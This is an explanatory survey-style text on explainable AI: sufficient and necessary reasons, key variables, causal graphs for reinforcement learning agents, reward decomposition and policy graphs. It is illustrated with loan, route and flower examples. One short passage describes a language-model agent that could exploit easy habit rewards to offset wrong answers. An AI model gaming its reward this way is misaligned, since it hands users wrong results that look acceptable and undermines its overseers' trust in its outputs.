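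A language model could instead write the task model from a plain description. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that task models written this way frequently contain errors. One example has separate variables for a tile being "clear" and being "free", which mean the same thing, and another swaps the start and destination of a walk. The paper's system checks each action for errors like these, then runs planning programs on a sample problem and accepts the model once one of them finds a plan. That last check is reasonable for producing plans, but it misses omitted requirements, which are particularly harmful for explanation. If the model omits the fact that mixing requires a whisk, for example, the planner finds a plan even more easily.

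The other big assumption is that one can estimate how much effort a model demands of a person. Nobody has a formula for this effort, Comp_H. The paper discusses psychological models of reasoning and learning the function from data on people, but identifies no existing technique that could provide it. It instead uses stand-ins, such as the time a planning program needs or the length of the description, and a user study to decide which transformations to prefer. The stand-ins can give conflicting results. On one set of driving problems, simplification shrank the model from about 422 to 51, yet the planning program took about twice as long to solve it (0.13 seconds instead of 0.06). In the user study, too, the time people took didn't simply increase with the length of the text.

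The framework also assumes that the user knows nothing about the task model beforehand and that the system's decision is the best one available. Many learned policies don't meet the second assumption. If the user's alternative is better, there is no true criterion to find, and *Bridging the Gap* points out that the sensible response is to switch to the user's plan.

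## Choosing the key variables

The search that simplified the robot cook's task model chose its variables by solving a series of planning problems. Often there is no task model, only a rule, a trained classifier or a game-playing agent that one can run on different inputs. Running it is enough to test which variables matter, but a variable can be unimportant in several senses. It may make no difference in any of the cases considered, be unnecessary for guaranteeing one particular decision, have little influence on how much the results vary, or lie off the causal path from an action to its goal. Each sense has its own test, and the tests can give different answers for the same variable.

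All of these methods must start with a list of named variables. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining the decisions of trained agents, leaves this list to the user because there is often more than one sensible way to divide up a situation. For example, a rover's location could be one variable or two coordinates, so a diagonal move could change one variable or two. Finding variables inside a neural network is a separate problem.

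### Variables that make no difference in any case

The flower rules that Saribatur and colleagues simplified are short enough to work through in full:

- needs water ← lives in water
- needs water ← lives in mud
- scent ← spiky leaves, needs water, head larger than leaves

The arrow means "if", and the last rule applies only when all three of its conditions are true. The example has three flowers:

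| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spiky | water | larger than leaves | yes |
| 2 | spiky | mud | smaller than leaves | no |
| 3 | spiky | sand | larger than leaves | no |

Write *P* for the rules, χ for the set of cases and *F* for the facts about one case. AS(*P* ∪ *F*), the answer set, contains those facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A simplification *m* removes details, by treating them as always true, or groups them. The details are irrelevant over χ if, for every *F* in χ,

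*m*(AS(*P* ∪ *F*)) = AS(*m*(*P*) ∪ *m*(*F*))

In words, running the full rules and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then running the rules.

Here *m* removes "spiky leaves" and merges "lives in water" with "lives in mud", which leaves two rules:

- needs water ← lives in water or mud
- scent ← needs water, head larger than leaves

Both the full and the simplified rules add "needs water" and "scent" to the known facts about the first flower. Under both versions, the second flower needs water but has no scent, and nothing follows for the third. The simplified rules have to keep the size of the head, because without it the second flower would have a scent.

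A flower that has smooth leaves, lives in water and has a large head has no scent under the full rules, but the simplified rules give it one. Adding this single case means that "spiky leaves" can no longer be left out of the rule. Once it is restored, water and mud can still be grouped together.

The test is therefore only as reliable as the set of cases. If the set contained only the first flower, all three of its features would pass as irrelevant. "Irrelevant" here means that a feature doesn't help to tell these three flowers apart. Spiky leaves are irrelevant in this sense but still a condition for having a scent. Saribatur and colleagues similarly note that one recognises a Siamese cat by its eye colour and not by its whiskers, which every cat has. Someone who wants to breed scented flowers needs to know about the leaves, even though they don't explain why this flower has a scent and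 that one doesn't.

Exact irrelevance works best when one can list all the cases, such as every starting position of a puzzle. Suppose a robot may move only coloured blocks, and every block in every starting position is coloured. A full trace would then mention colour at every move for no benefit. (Saribatur and colleagues also tried both kinds of simplification on people, with different benefits for each.)

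For a trained agent, exact equality is usually too much to ask, since two situations rarely have precisely the same values. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser version. A variable is relevant if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. They measure the difference between two states *s* and *s*′ by the largest gap in the value of any action:

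*D*(*s*, *s*′) = max over *a* of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|

The error ε of a set of variables is the largest such gap between two states with the same values for those variables. The best agent that uses only those variables loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This guarantee is weak in practice, because the bound is 200ε when γ = 0.9 and 20,000ε when γ = 0.99.

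One small example has four numbered positions in a loop, with rewards at 1 and 3. An agent that knows only whether its position is even can stay put at odd numbers and move on from even ones, which is the best policy and earns 9.5 on average. An agent that knows only whether its position is divisible by three can't distinguish 1 from 2, so it walks away from the reward at 1 and earns 9.1.

Raman and colleagues tested their selection method on five tasks by keeping a quarter of the candidate variables and training new agents on those alone. When the agents could observe the variables without error, the method did better than three simpler ones on four of the tasks. In one of these, a simulation of insulin dosing, it scored 44% higher than the next best method. One of the simpler methods picked the variables that changed most, but a variable can change constantly without affecting the decision.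 On the fifth task, the video game Pong, the new method did poorly.

These agents have only the selected variables, so an explanation in terms of those variables is true of them by construction. The same calculation could show which distinctions an existing agent doesn't need. But the method takes its states from the agent's runs, so a situation that the agent rarely encounters can cause the same problem as the smooth-leaved flower.

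### The values that guarantee one decision

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's savings cover it, or if the applicant has a steady income and either a clean credit record or a guarantor. Ana has all four and gets the loan. Which of these facts explain the bank's decision?

One answer is a *sufficient set*, a set of her values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) gives the standard definition. If *g* is the decision rule and *x* the applicant, a set *S* of variables is sufficient if *g*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*) for every *x*′ that agrees with *x* on *S*. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. For Ana, we can fix some of her values and try every combination of the others:

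| Values held fixed | Combinations of the rest | Approved | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 8 | 8 | yes |
| Income | 8 | 7 | no |
| Clean record and guarantor | 4 | 3 | no |
| Income and clean record | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Income and guarantor | 4 | 4 | yes |

So the decision has three minimal sufficient sets, and the smallest contains only her savings.

The usual procedure starts with all the values and drops them one at a time, putting a value back if the decision is no longer certain without it. The result can depend on the order, as *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) notes. If we try Ana's savings first, we can drop them, because her income and record still guarantee the loan. We then keep the income, drop the record and keep the guarantor, so the result is "income and guarantor". If we try the savings last, only the savings remain.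 Both results are minimal, meaning that they contain nothing redundant, but one is twice as long as the other. Finding the smallest set is generally harder, according to *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), because it means searching among all the minimal ones.

A simpler strategy is to change one input at a time and report those that reverse the decision. It finds none for Ana, who would still get the loan after losing any one of her four advantages. It works better for Ben, who has a steady income but no savings, clean record or guarantor. The bank refuses him, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of those three missing advantages. Gaining any one of them would get him the loan.

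If Ana asks why the bank approved her application rather than refusing it, she may want to know what would have led to a refusal. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) addresses this question with *necessary reasons*, conditions whose violation changes either the decision or the reason for it. Ana's necessary reasons are that she has savings or income, and that she has savings, a clean record or a guarantor. She would lose the loan if either were false.

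Sufficient sets can be long. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) examined a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, the decision had 30 minimal sufficient sets, and the two shortest contained nine votes each, which isn't much simpler than listing all 16. They also computed a shorter explanation with a weaker guarantee, made up of three of the congressman's yes-votes, on a freeze in doctors' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. The classifier would still have classified him as a Republican if he had switched his other four yes-votes to no, but the guarantee doesn't cover switching a no to a yes. Another option, known as an anchor, requires only that the decision be very likely to stay the same.

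Checking also becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, fixing five leaves 33,554,432 combinations of the rest, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Shih and colleagues first converted the classifier into a compact decision diagram, which had 630 nodes for the votes. Each explanation then took about 0.02 seconds to compute, but the conversion itself can take exponential time.

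Comparing several sufficient sets can sometimes reveal bias. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes a program that decides on university applicants. One of the features it uses is whether they come from a rich hometown, which is a protected feature. The decision about one applicant, Scott, is biased because all four of his sufficient sets include a protected feature. If only some of them did, the decision would be unbiased, but the program would certainly make a biased decision about someone else. Showing a user only one set, as most explanations would, can therefore hide bias or suggest bias that isn't there.

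A short set of key variables doesn't always help, because the user may not understand them. In *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis give the example of a patient with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome. The explanation contains only one fact, but the patient has never heard of the syndrome. They suggest working out what the explanation implies in terms the patient knows: here, that the disease is hereditary, blurs his vision and isn't myopia.

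### The few choices that control the rest

A sufficient set explains a single decision, but a committee planning a large project may want to know which of its many choices deserve a debate. In *"SHORT"er Reasoning About Larger Requirements Models*, Mathew, Menzies and colleagues (2017) call a small set of choices *keys* if fixing them sharply reduces the variation in the results. Let *V* be the variance of the results when all choices are random, and *V*′ the variance when the choices in a set *K* are fixed and the rest are random. Then *K* contains the keys if *K* is much smaller than the full set of choices and *V*′ is much smaller than *V*.

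The loan rule can show how this works. If all 16 combinations of the inputs are equally common, the bank approves 11 of them. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), here 11/16 × 5/16 = 0.215. Fixing one input changes it as follows:

| Input | Variance if yes | Variance if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| Income | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
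| Clean record | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.211 |
| Guarantor | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.211 |

Savings come closest to being a key variable. Knowing whether an applicant has savings almost halves the variance of the outcome on average, whereas knowing about the record or the guarantor hardly reduces it. But the reduction comes entirely from applicants who have savings. For those who don't, the outcome is slightly less certain than before, so the value one fixes matters as well as the variable.

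Mathew and colleagues applied the idea to eight diagrams of goals and options for real projects. Their program, SHORT, works in four steps:

1. It makes choices in random order and works out what each implies for the rest of the diagram, ignoring links that would lead to a contradiction.
2. It improves these samples by recombining the better ones, aiming to meet more goals at a lower cost.
3. It ranks each choice by how often it appears in the best 10% of results compared with the rest.
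4. It fixes the top choice and makes the others at random 20 times, then does the same with the top two, the top three and so on, recording the median result and the spread each time.

One diagram about modernising old computer systems had 24 choices. After the first three (adopt one software specification, reject a particular framework and don't buy a new database), the median levelled off and the spread shrank sharply. The committee could settle those three and did not need to worry about the other 21.

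Mathew and colleagues claim that, in general, about 12% of the choices are enough, but their results look messier to me. They mention two exceptions, in which coverage of the goals kept improving until a quarter of the choices were fixed. In a third diagram, the share of goals met rose from 60% to 70% only after half of the choices were fixed. The main table for the other diagrams gives the goals met and the cost, but not the spread, which defines a key. Still, the general pattern is old. They cite data-mining work from the 1990s in which researchers could ignore up to 80% of the variables without making classification less accurate.

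An explanation based on SHORT's keys depends on the committee's own criteria, because the keys are the choices that lead to good results by those criteria. If cost stops mattering, the program has to run again. Keys also show what controls the results in general, which may have little to do with a particular case. Savings are the closest thing to a key in the loan rule, but an applicant without savings who gets a loan because of her income and guarantor needs a different explanation.

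### The links between an action and its goal

A causal graph shows which variables affect which others. Unlike these tests, it also shows what an action is for, because one can follow the graph from the action to the reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built such graphs for reinforcement learning agents, including one that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with nine variables and four actions.

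In their graph, each arrow belongs to an action. The numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, for example, but only when the agent trains soldiers. Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows by hand. The program then used the agent's experience to learn equations for how strongly each action changes each variable. To explain an action, it follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the rewards at the end. For building a supply depot, the chain is

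supply depots → army size → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The method then keeps only the first and last links of the chain. The reasoning is that people care most about the goal when they explain an action, but the goal alone is too remote to explain the action without its immediate effect. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simple rule of thumb. In the depot example it removes nothing, because the chain has only two links.

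Comparison with a foil shortens that explanation. A user asks why the agent didn't build barracks when it had one supply depot, two barracks and an army of 22. According to the equations, building barracks would be the right choice if the agent had three depots and everything else were the same. The program keeps only the goal and what differs between the two situations. It answers that a supply depot is more desirable because the agent is trying to get more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. The answer omits the army because its size is 22 in both situations. But the army was also the link between depots and destruction, so somebody new to the game might well wonder how the two are related.

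Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online and split evenly into four groups. One group saw only video of the agent playing. Another could also ask for explanations that named a relevant variable for each action. A third got causal explanations, and a fourth got more detailed causal explanations that included the smallest individual actions. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

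| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group given no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group given relevant variables (p = 0.034). The gains are modest, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The difference between the two causal groups wasn't significant (p = 0.735), so the study doesn't show that leaving out the detail helped, though it apparently did no harm. The explanations also didn't significantly increase trust in the agent.

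The same group soon revised the method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about the agent. Most of these referred to a future action that the current one would make possible, for example that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The new version therefore names that next action. In the depot example, this would restore roughly what the old version left out. The new version also uses decision trees to represent the agent's policy, because the equations had often predicted its actions poorly. In a study with 90 people, it did better than two other kinds of explanation. The graph was still made by hand, as *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out.

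Later methods learn the arrows from data. A method from 2023 tested whether pairs of variables remained related once others were held constant, which becomes very slow as the number of variables grows. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates how much raising one variable changes another while adjusting for the rest, and keeps the arrow only if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero. It tests each ordered pair once, so 14 variables need 182 tests. The arrows aren't tied to particular actions, because dozens of actions happen at once in a game with many units. People still have to choose the variables, which in the paper's main example are the numbers of each type of unit.

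In a small study, eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in a strategy game. They got eight out of eight questions right with the causal graph for the current situation, and four out of eight with feature attribution scores and the ability to look back at earlier moments. The result is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues present it as exploratory. They also say that their graph describes how the agent behaves, not how it reasons internally.

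### When variables go together

The tests disagree most when variables are linked. Consider a bank that refuses everyone who has been bankrupt and approves everyone else. Every bankruptcy puts a court notice on the applicant's file, but notices can have other causes too. There are then three possible kinds of applicant: those with neither, those with only a notice, and those with both. The bank's rule doesn't use the notice. (Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use an abstract example with the same structure.)

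| Test | Result for the court notice |
|---|---|
| Exact irrelevance | Irrelevant: without it, the rule gives every applicant the same decision |
| Sufficient set | "No notice" is sufficient for approval, since it rules out bankruptcy |
| Keys | If the three kinds are equally common, knowing about the notice cuts the variance by a quarter, from 0.222 to 0.167 on average |
| Causal graph | No arrow leads from the notice to the decision |

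All four results are correct. Sufficiency and variance depend on what we can infer about the other variables from a value, and we can infer a lot about bankruptcy from the notice. The causal graph shows that changing only the notice would have no effect. The results also depend on which applicants we allow. If we include the impossible applicant who went bankrupt without a notice, "no notice" is no longer sufficient. If we vary the two inputs independently, knowing about the notice doesn't reduce the variance.

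*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found that excluding impossible cases makes sufficient sets substantially shorter. But some of these shorter sets are of the "no notice" kind, and there can be a great many of them. Cooper and Amgoud describe a decision that depends on one variable, which is true exactly when at least half of the others are. With 20 others, all of them true, any 10 are sufficient, which gives 184,756 misleading explanations alongside the good one.

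They solve this by preferring the explanation that covers the most possible cases. "Never bankrupt" applies to two of the three kinds of applicant and "no notice" to only one of those two, so "no notice" is dropped. Finding the explanation with the widest coverage is considerably harder to compute. Working from a sample of cases takes less computation, but makes the explanations of different decisions somewhat less consistent with each other.

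Exact irrelevance also has a problem with linked variables. Suppose a rule requires both a steady income and a clean record, and every applicant on the list has either both or neither. Removing either condition alone changes no decision, so each passes the test, but removing both makes the rule approve everyone. One therefore has to repeat the test after each removal instead of testing every variable once and removing all that pass.

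Causal graphs are the most resistant to such links when people who know the domain draw them. When a program learns the arrows, it can conclude that one variable affects another when a third variable causes both. Two types of unit that appear late in a game will seem to influence each other, so Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time as a variable when they estimate the arrows. This corrects only for shared causes that somebody thought to include.

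The choice of test should therefore follow from the question. Exact irrelevance suits "What distinguishes these cases?" if the list of cases is complete. A sufficient set, preferably one with wide coverage, answers "Why did this applicant get this decision?", and the necessary reasons answer "Why not the other decision?" Keys suit a group that wants to know which choices to settle first. Only a causal graph can show what an action is for, or what would happen if something changed. Without one, an applicant who hears that "no court notice" was enough for approval might reasonably conclude that getting a notice removed would help, even though it wouldn't at this bank.

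## Splitting a choice into reasons and keeping the decisive ones

People often want reasons rather than variables. Someone who asks why a navigation program picked route A over route B probably wants to hear that A is safer, and perhaps that it uses more fuel. If the program compares the routes only by their total values, giving such reasons means splitting each total into parts, as with the rover's two values, and then picking out the few that decide the comparison.

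### Pros that outweigh the cons

Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, call such a split a *value decomposition*. It assigns each named part, such as safety or fuel, its share of an option's total value. Subtracting route B's shares from route A's, part by part, gives a list of A's pros and cons. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Safety | Time | Comfort | Fuel | Toll | Total |
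|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +6 | +3 | +1 | −4 | −1 | +5 |

The *barrier* is the total size of the cons, here 4 + 1 = 5. Route A wins because its pros add up to 10, but it doesn't need all of them. Safety alone contributes 6, so A would still win if it were no faster and no more comfortable than B. The *minimal dominating set* is the smallest set of pros whose sum exceeds the barrier. If δ(*c*) is the difference for part *c*, we want the smallest set *M* of pros for which

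sum of δ(*c*) over *M* > sum of |δ(*c*)| over all the cons

Now suppose route A uses more fuel, so the fuel entry is −6. The barrier rises to 7, and safety alone is no longer enough. Safety and comfort add up to 7, which is only a tie. Safety and time add up to 9, so the explanation becomes "it's safer and faster".

The set is easy to find by adding the pros from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the barrier. At each step, no other set of the same size has a larger sum, so no smaller set could exceed the barrier.

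The formula in Erwig and Kumar's paper is less strict than the accompanying text, because it accepts any set of pros that outweighs the cons and contains nothing redundant. If comfort were +3 in the first example, "faster and more comfortable" would also qualify, since 3 + 3 exceeds 5, even though "safer" is shorter. Sufficient sets of input variables have the same ambiguity.

Erwig and Kumar tested how much the method shortens explanations by generating 20,000 random decisions for each of several settings. The minimal dominating set had about 55–60% fewer parts than the full list, even when the two options were within 1% of each other. The reduction was larger when the options were further apart, so the method helps least with close decisions, which people are most likely to question. Much of the reduction probably comes from leaving out the cons, which make up roughly half of the parts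 when two options are close.

### The same decision at several levels

Parts can have parts of their own. In one of Erwig and Kumar's examples, a buyer chooses between a Honda and a BMW by combining their own opinion (weighted 60%) with an expert's (40%). Each opinion covers price, fuel efficiency and safety. The Honda wins by 0.516 to 0.484, and the difference splits up as follows, in thousandths:

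| Honda minus BMW | Price | Fuel efficiency | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opinion | +60 | +36 | −48 | +48 |
| Expert's opinion | +16 | +32 | −64 | −16 |
| Total | +76 | +68 | −112 | +32 |

This is a tree with two levels below the root, and it gives three explanations:

- By person, the buyer's opinion (+48) outweighs the expert's (−16).
- By feature, price and fuel efficiency together (144) outweigh safety (112). Neither is enough alone.
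- In full detail, the barrier is again 112, and overcoming it takes the buyer's opinion of the price and of the fuel efficiency plus the expert's opinion of the fuel efficiency (128).

Erwig and Kumar warn that explanations at different levels are independent accounts of the same outcome, so the detailed one may not fill in the coarse one. Here the coarse explanation counts the expert as opposed to the Honda, while the detailed one needs the expert's support on fuel. They differ because adding up a branch of the tree cancels its pros against its cons. A program that lets users click on "the buyer's opinion" for more detail should therefore work out a new explanation for that level and present it as a new one.

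The level at which reasons are grouped can greatly affect the length of an explanation. Erwig and Kumar also analysed a choice of bridge material for rural counties in Wisconsin, where reinforced concrete beat prestressed concrete by 0.3204 to 0.3194. The full list had 18 parts, and 12 of them were needed to overcome the barrier. When the parts were grouped by criterion, maintenance was the only con, but all five other criteria were needed to outweigh it. When they were grouped by stakeholder, one reason was enough, because the state transport department's preference outweighed those of the consultants and the county officials.

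### When outcomes are uncertain

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) presents an earlier, similar method for planning under uncertainty. A Markov decision process is a task model in which actions can have random outcomes and situations earn rewards. The value of an action is a sum of terms λ × *r*, where λ is the expected number of times a rewarded situation will occur and *r* is its reward. The method keeps the fewest terms needed to show that the chosen action is best, even if every omitted term has its lowest possible value.

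Suppose a program recommends two courses to a student. She has a 90% chance of passing the first, which earns 100 points, and failing it earns 0. She has an 80% chance of passing the second, which earns 20, and failing it costs 10. The expected value of the recommendation is 90 + 16 − 2 = 104 points. To test whether the first course is enough to explain the recommendation, the method assumes she will fail the second, which lowers the value to 90 − 10 = 80. If the best alternative is worth 70, the recommendation still beats it, so the explanation only needs to mention the first course. It would have to mention both if the best alternative were worth 85.

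Khan and colleagues tried this on a real course-advising problem with 117.4 million states. The reward had only four possible terms, and no explanation needed more than two. For a second program, which prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands, explanations needed at most six of 19 terms. Explanations with few terms could still be hard to read. For example, a caregiver would have read that doing nothing was likely to lead to a state with no prompt "about 12.71 times".

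They also showed the course explanations to 37 students, who gave 111 ratings. In 59% of cases the students understood the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it helped them decide. They initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine. Many asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. The original explanation didn't show this, because it gave the terms only for the recommended action. Khan and colleagues then extended the program to show the same terms for the alternative.

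### Agents that learn from rewards

A planner can calculate the parts of a value from its task model. A reinforcement learning agent usually learns only the total for each action, so the parts are lost unless it learns them separately. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues had the programmer label each reward with a type. The agent learns one Q-value per type and still picks the action with the highest sum.

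The test agent collected fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning, with one reward type for each of eight fruits and one for lightning strikes. In one state, the agent moved right. Compared with moving left, this was worth an extra 0.14 for one fruit, which outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Compared with moving up, it took the advantages for three fruits (0.22 in total) to outweigh the disadvantages (0.20). One reason was enough to justify the choice for the vast majority of pairs of actions.

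Learning each part separately can lead an agent to make bad decisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, examined an earlier method, HRA, that learns each part as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure. Going up would have collected it and ended the game. The agent instead walked into a wall until time ran out, because it predicted that it would collect both the treasure and some gold later. Each prediction was reasonable for an agent pursuing only that reward, but no single course of action could collect both.

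Their own method updates every part using the same next action, the one with the highest total:

*Q*(*c*, *s*, *a*) moves towards *r*(*c*) + γ*Q*(*c*, *s*′, *a*⁺)

Here *c* is the reward type, *s*′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and *a*⁺ is the best action overall in *s*′. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

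*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HRA and checked, in a driving environment, that the agent learned about as well as one without separate parts. This is a sensible check on performance, but it doesn't show that the explanations are good, because HRA can perform well even when its parts wrongly predict the reward the agent will receive.

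When the parts are right, they can show what the agent has learned to prioritize. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft. Near the landing pad, the decisive pros were low speed and closeness to the pad, although one would expect avoiding a crash to dominate. Both were small rewards that the designers had added to speed up learning.

Later work extended the approach to agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with a simple version performed worse than ordinarily trained agents, but did about as well after two corrections. With continuous actions there may be no obvious alternative to compare against, so the researchers measure a part's *influence*, meaning how far the preferred action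 would shift without it. A large part has almost no influence if it is the same for every action, like the 100 points for the rock in the rover example.

### Naming the parts

All these methods need someone to define the parts in advance, and an explanation can't include a part that the designer left out. Many students in Khan and colleagues' study wanted the advice to take account of their interests and career plans. The program had no parts for these, so its explanations couldn't include them, even as cons.

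The result also depends on how the designer divides the reasons. In the first route example, safety (+6) alone beat a barrier of 5. If the designer had split safety into collisions, road surface and lighting, worth 2 each, the largest pro would be time (+3), and the method would need time and two of the safety parts to exceed the barrier. The explanation would then list time first, when before it could omit time, even though the routes and their values had not changed. Grouping the three safety parts in a tree avoids this, but someone has to decide how to group them.

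Language models can now do some of this work. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the code that calculates an agent's reward and asks it to rewrite the code with named parts. A simulator then runs the agent forward and adds up each part, so the agent doesn't need to be retrained. In a test on a controller that keeps water in two tanks at the right levels, the parts showed that the controller first concentrated on one tank and later corrected both. The method needs the reward code and a simulator, which an outside user may not have. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) asks a language model to write a racing agent's reward as separate named parts before training begins.

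### Showing the cons as well

"It's safer" is a sufficient reason to prefer route A, but it omits that A uses more fuel and charges a toll. This can make a close decision look obvious. In the first example the total advantage was 5 points, but a user who hears only about safety might assume that A was better in every respect.

Shorter explanations make this worse. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a system that explains how a ship avoids collisions. To avoid overloading the user, the system names only the criterion on which the chosen manoeuvre most improves on the alternative. The largest pro alone may not justify the choice, as in the second route example, where safety was worth 6 and the barrier was 7.

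The drawback that a list of winning reasons leaves out may be the most important fact about the choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model agent whose reward was the sum of points for a correct answer and points for good working habits, such as low cost and little repetition. The habits were often easier to learn, so the agent could use them to make up for wrong answers. If a sum like this decided between two answers, the cheaper one could win despite being wrong, and a list of winning reasons could include its low cost but not its error.

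Juozapaitis and colleagues address this by adding the fewest cons that make all the listed pros necessary. They add up the listed pros except the smallest, then look for the smallest set of cons whose total exceeds that sum. In the second route example, the pros are safety (6) and time (3). Without time, the sum is 6. Fuel alone only equals that, so the explanation has to list both fuel and the toll. Erwig and Kumar (2021), in *Explainable dynamic programming*, describe the same idea as a "minimal forcing set". In their example, an app matches people on ten interests. Three pros explain the match, but all five cons are needed to show why two pros wouldn't have been enough.

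This remedy has a flaw when only one pro is listed. Leaving that pro out gives a sum of zero, which any single con exceeds, so the explanation names just one con however many there are. If route A had five cons worth 1 each, the user would hear about only one of them, a fifth of the barrier.

Reporting the total barrier solves this and adds little length: "Route A is safer (+6), which outweighs its higher fuel use and the toll (−5 together)." If there are many cons, one can name the largest and give the total for the rest.

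The numbers still reflect the program's priorities, and a user who cares more about fuel may disagree with them. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) therefore expresses both sides of a tradeoff in familiar units. Its robot might explain that it rejected a route that would take 5 minutes less because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. In an experiment, people judged whether the robot's plan was the best available for a given set of preferences. These explanations significantly improved their accuracy and confidence.

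## Grouping similar situations into a small graph of behaviour

A list of reasons explains one choice, but someone who works next to a robot every day may want to know how it behaves in general, which requires a summary of the whole policy. One way to summarise it is to group the states that the system treats alike and draw a graph with a small number of these groups as nodes. Each arrow is labelled with the probability that the system's next action takes it from one group to another. A reader can find the group the system is in now and follow the arrows to see what will probably happen over the next few steps.

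### Building the graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) calls such a summary an abstract policy graph. The method works on a finished policy. It needs a record of moves (state, action and next state) and the agent's estimate of each state's value, which is the total reward the agent expects from that state onward. Learning agents usually have both after training.

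A small version of the test task shows the steps. An agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 also requires item 4, and making an item uses up whatever it required. Starting with nothing, the agent makes item 4, item 3, item 4 again and finally item 1. There is also an item 2, which doesn't help. The agent loses one point for each action except the last.

The method first sorts the states by the action that the policy takes in them:

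| Next action | Items in stock | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Make item 4 | None, or only item 2 | −3 |
| Make item 4 | Item 3, with or without item 2 | −1 |
| Make item 3 | Item 4, with or without item 2 | −2 |
| Make item 1 | Items 3 and 4, with or without item 2 | 0 |

Next, it looks within each group for a yes-or-no variable that makes a large difference to the value. A variable's importance is the size of

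(average value when true − average value when false) × √(share true × share false)

Suppose the four states in the "make item 4" group are equally common. Having item 3 raises the average value from −3 to −1, so its importance is 2 × √(½ × ½) = 1. Having item 2 makes no difference, so its importance is 0. The method finds the variable with the highest importance in any group, splits that group on it, and repeats until no importance exceeds a threshold. It then calculates the share of recorded moves from each group that led to each other group, and writes these shares on the arrows.

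Splitting the "make item 4" group by whether the agent has item 3 leaves four nodes for the eight states. The nodes form a chain (make item 4, make item 3, make item 4 again, make item 1) in which every arrow has a probability of 1. The splits also describe the groups. For example, one group consists of exactly the states in which the agent has item 3 and makes item 4.

This split happens only if the importance exceeds a threshold, which Topin and Veloso set to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Here both the importance and the threshold are 1, so the method as written would stop too early and give "make item 4" two arrows of 0.5 each. The agent's progress would then look random, although nothing in this task is. Topin and Veloso treat the importance as the expected change in value when the variable switches, but the square root is never more than ½,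 so the actual change is at least twice the importance. A lower threshold would be safer but would produce more nodes.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on larger tasks of the same kind. With 15 items there are 32,768 states, and a graph built from a tenth of the unfinished ones still correctly classified variables as important or unimportant over 93% of the time. The largest task had over a billion states. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states doubled with each item. However, Topin and Veloso generated the tasks so that finishing one took about two steps per item, and the graphs might not stay as small for tasks that take much longer.

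### What the number on an arrow means

When states in a group have different chances of leading somewhere, the arrow shows an average. Suppose a group has three states, and we follow the agent for 100 visits to the group:

| State | Visits | Chance of moving to group B | Moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Second | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Third | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Whole group | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |

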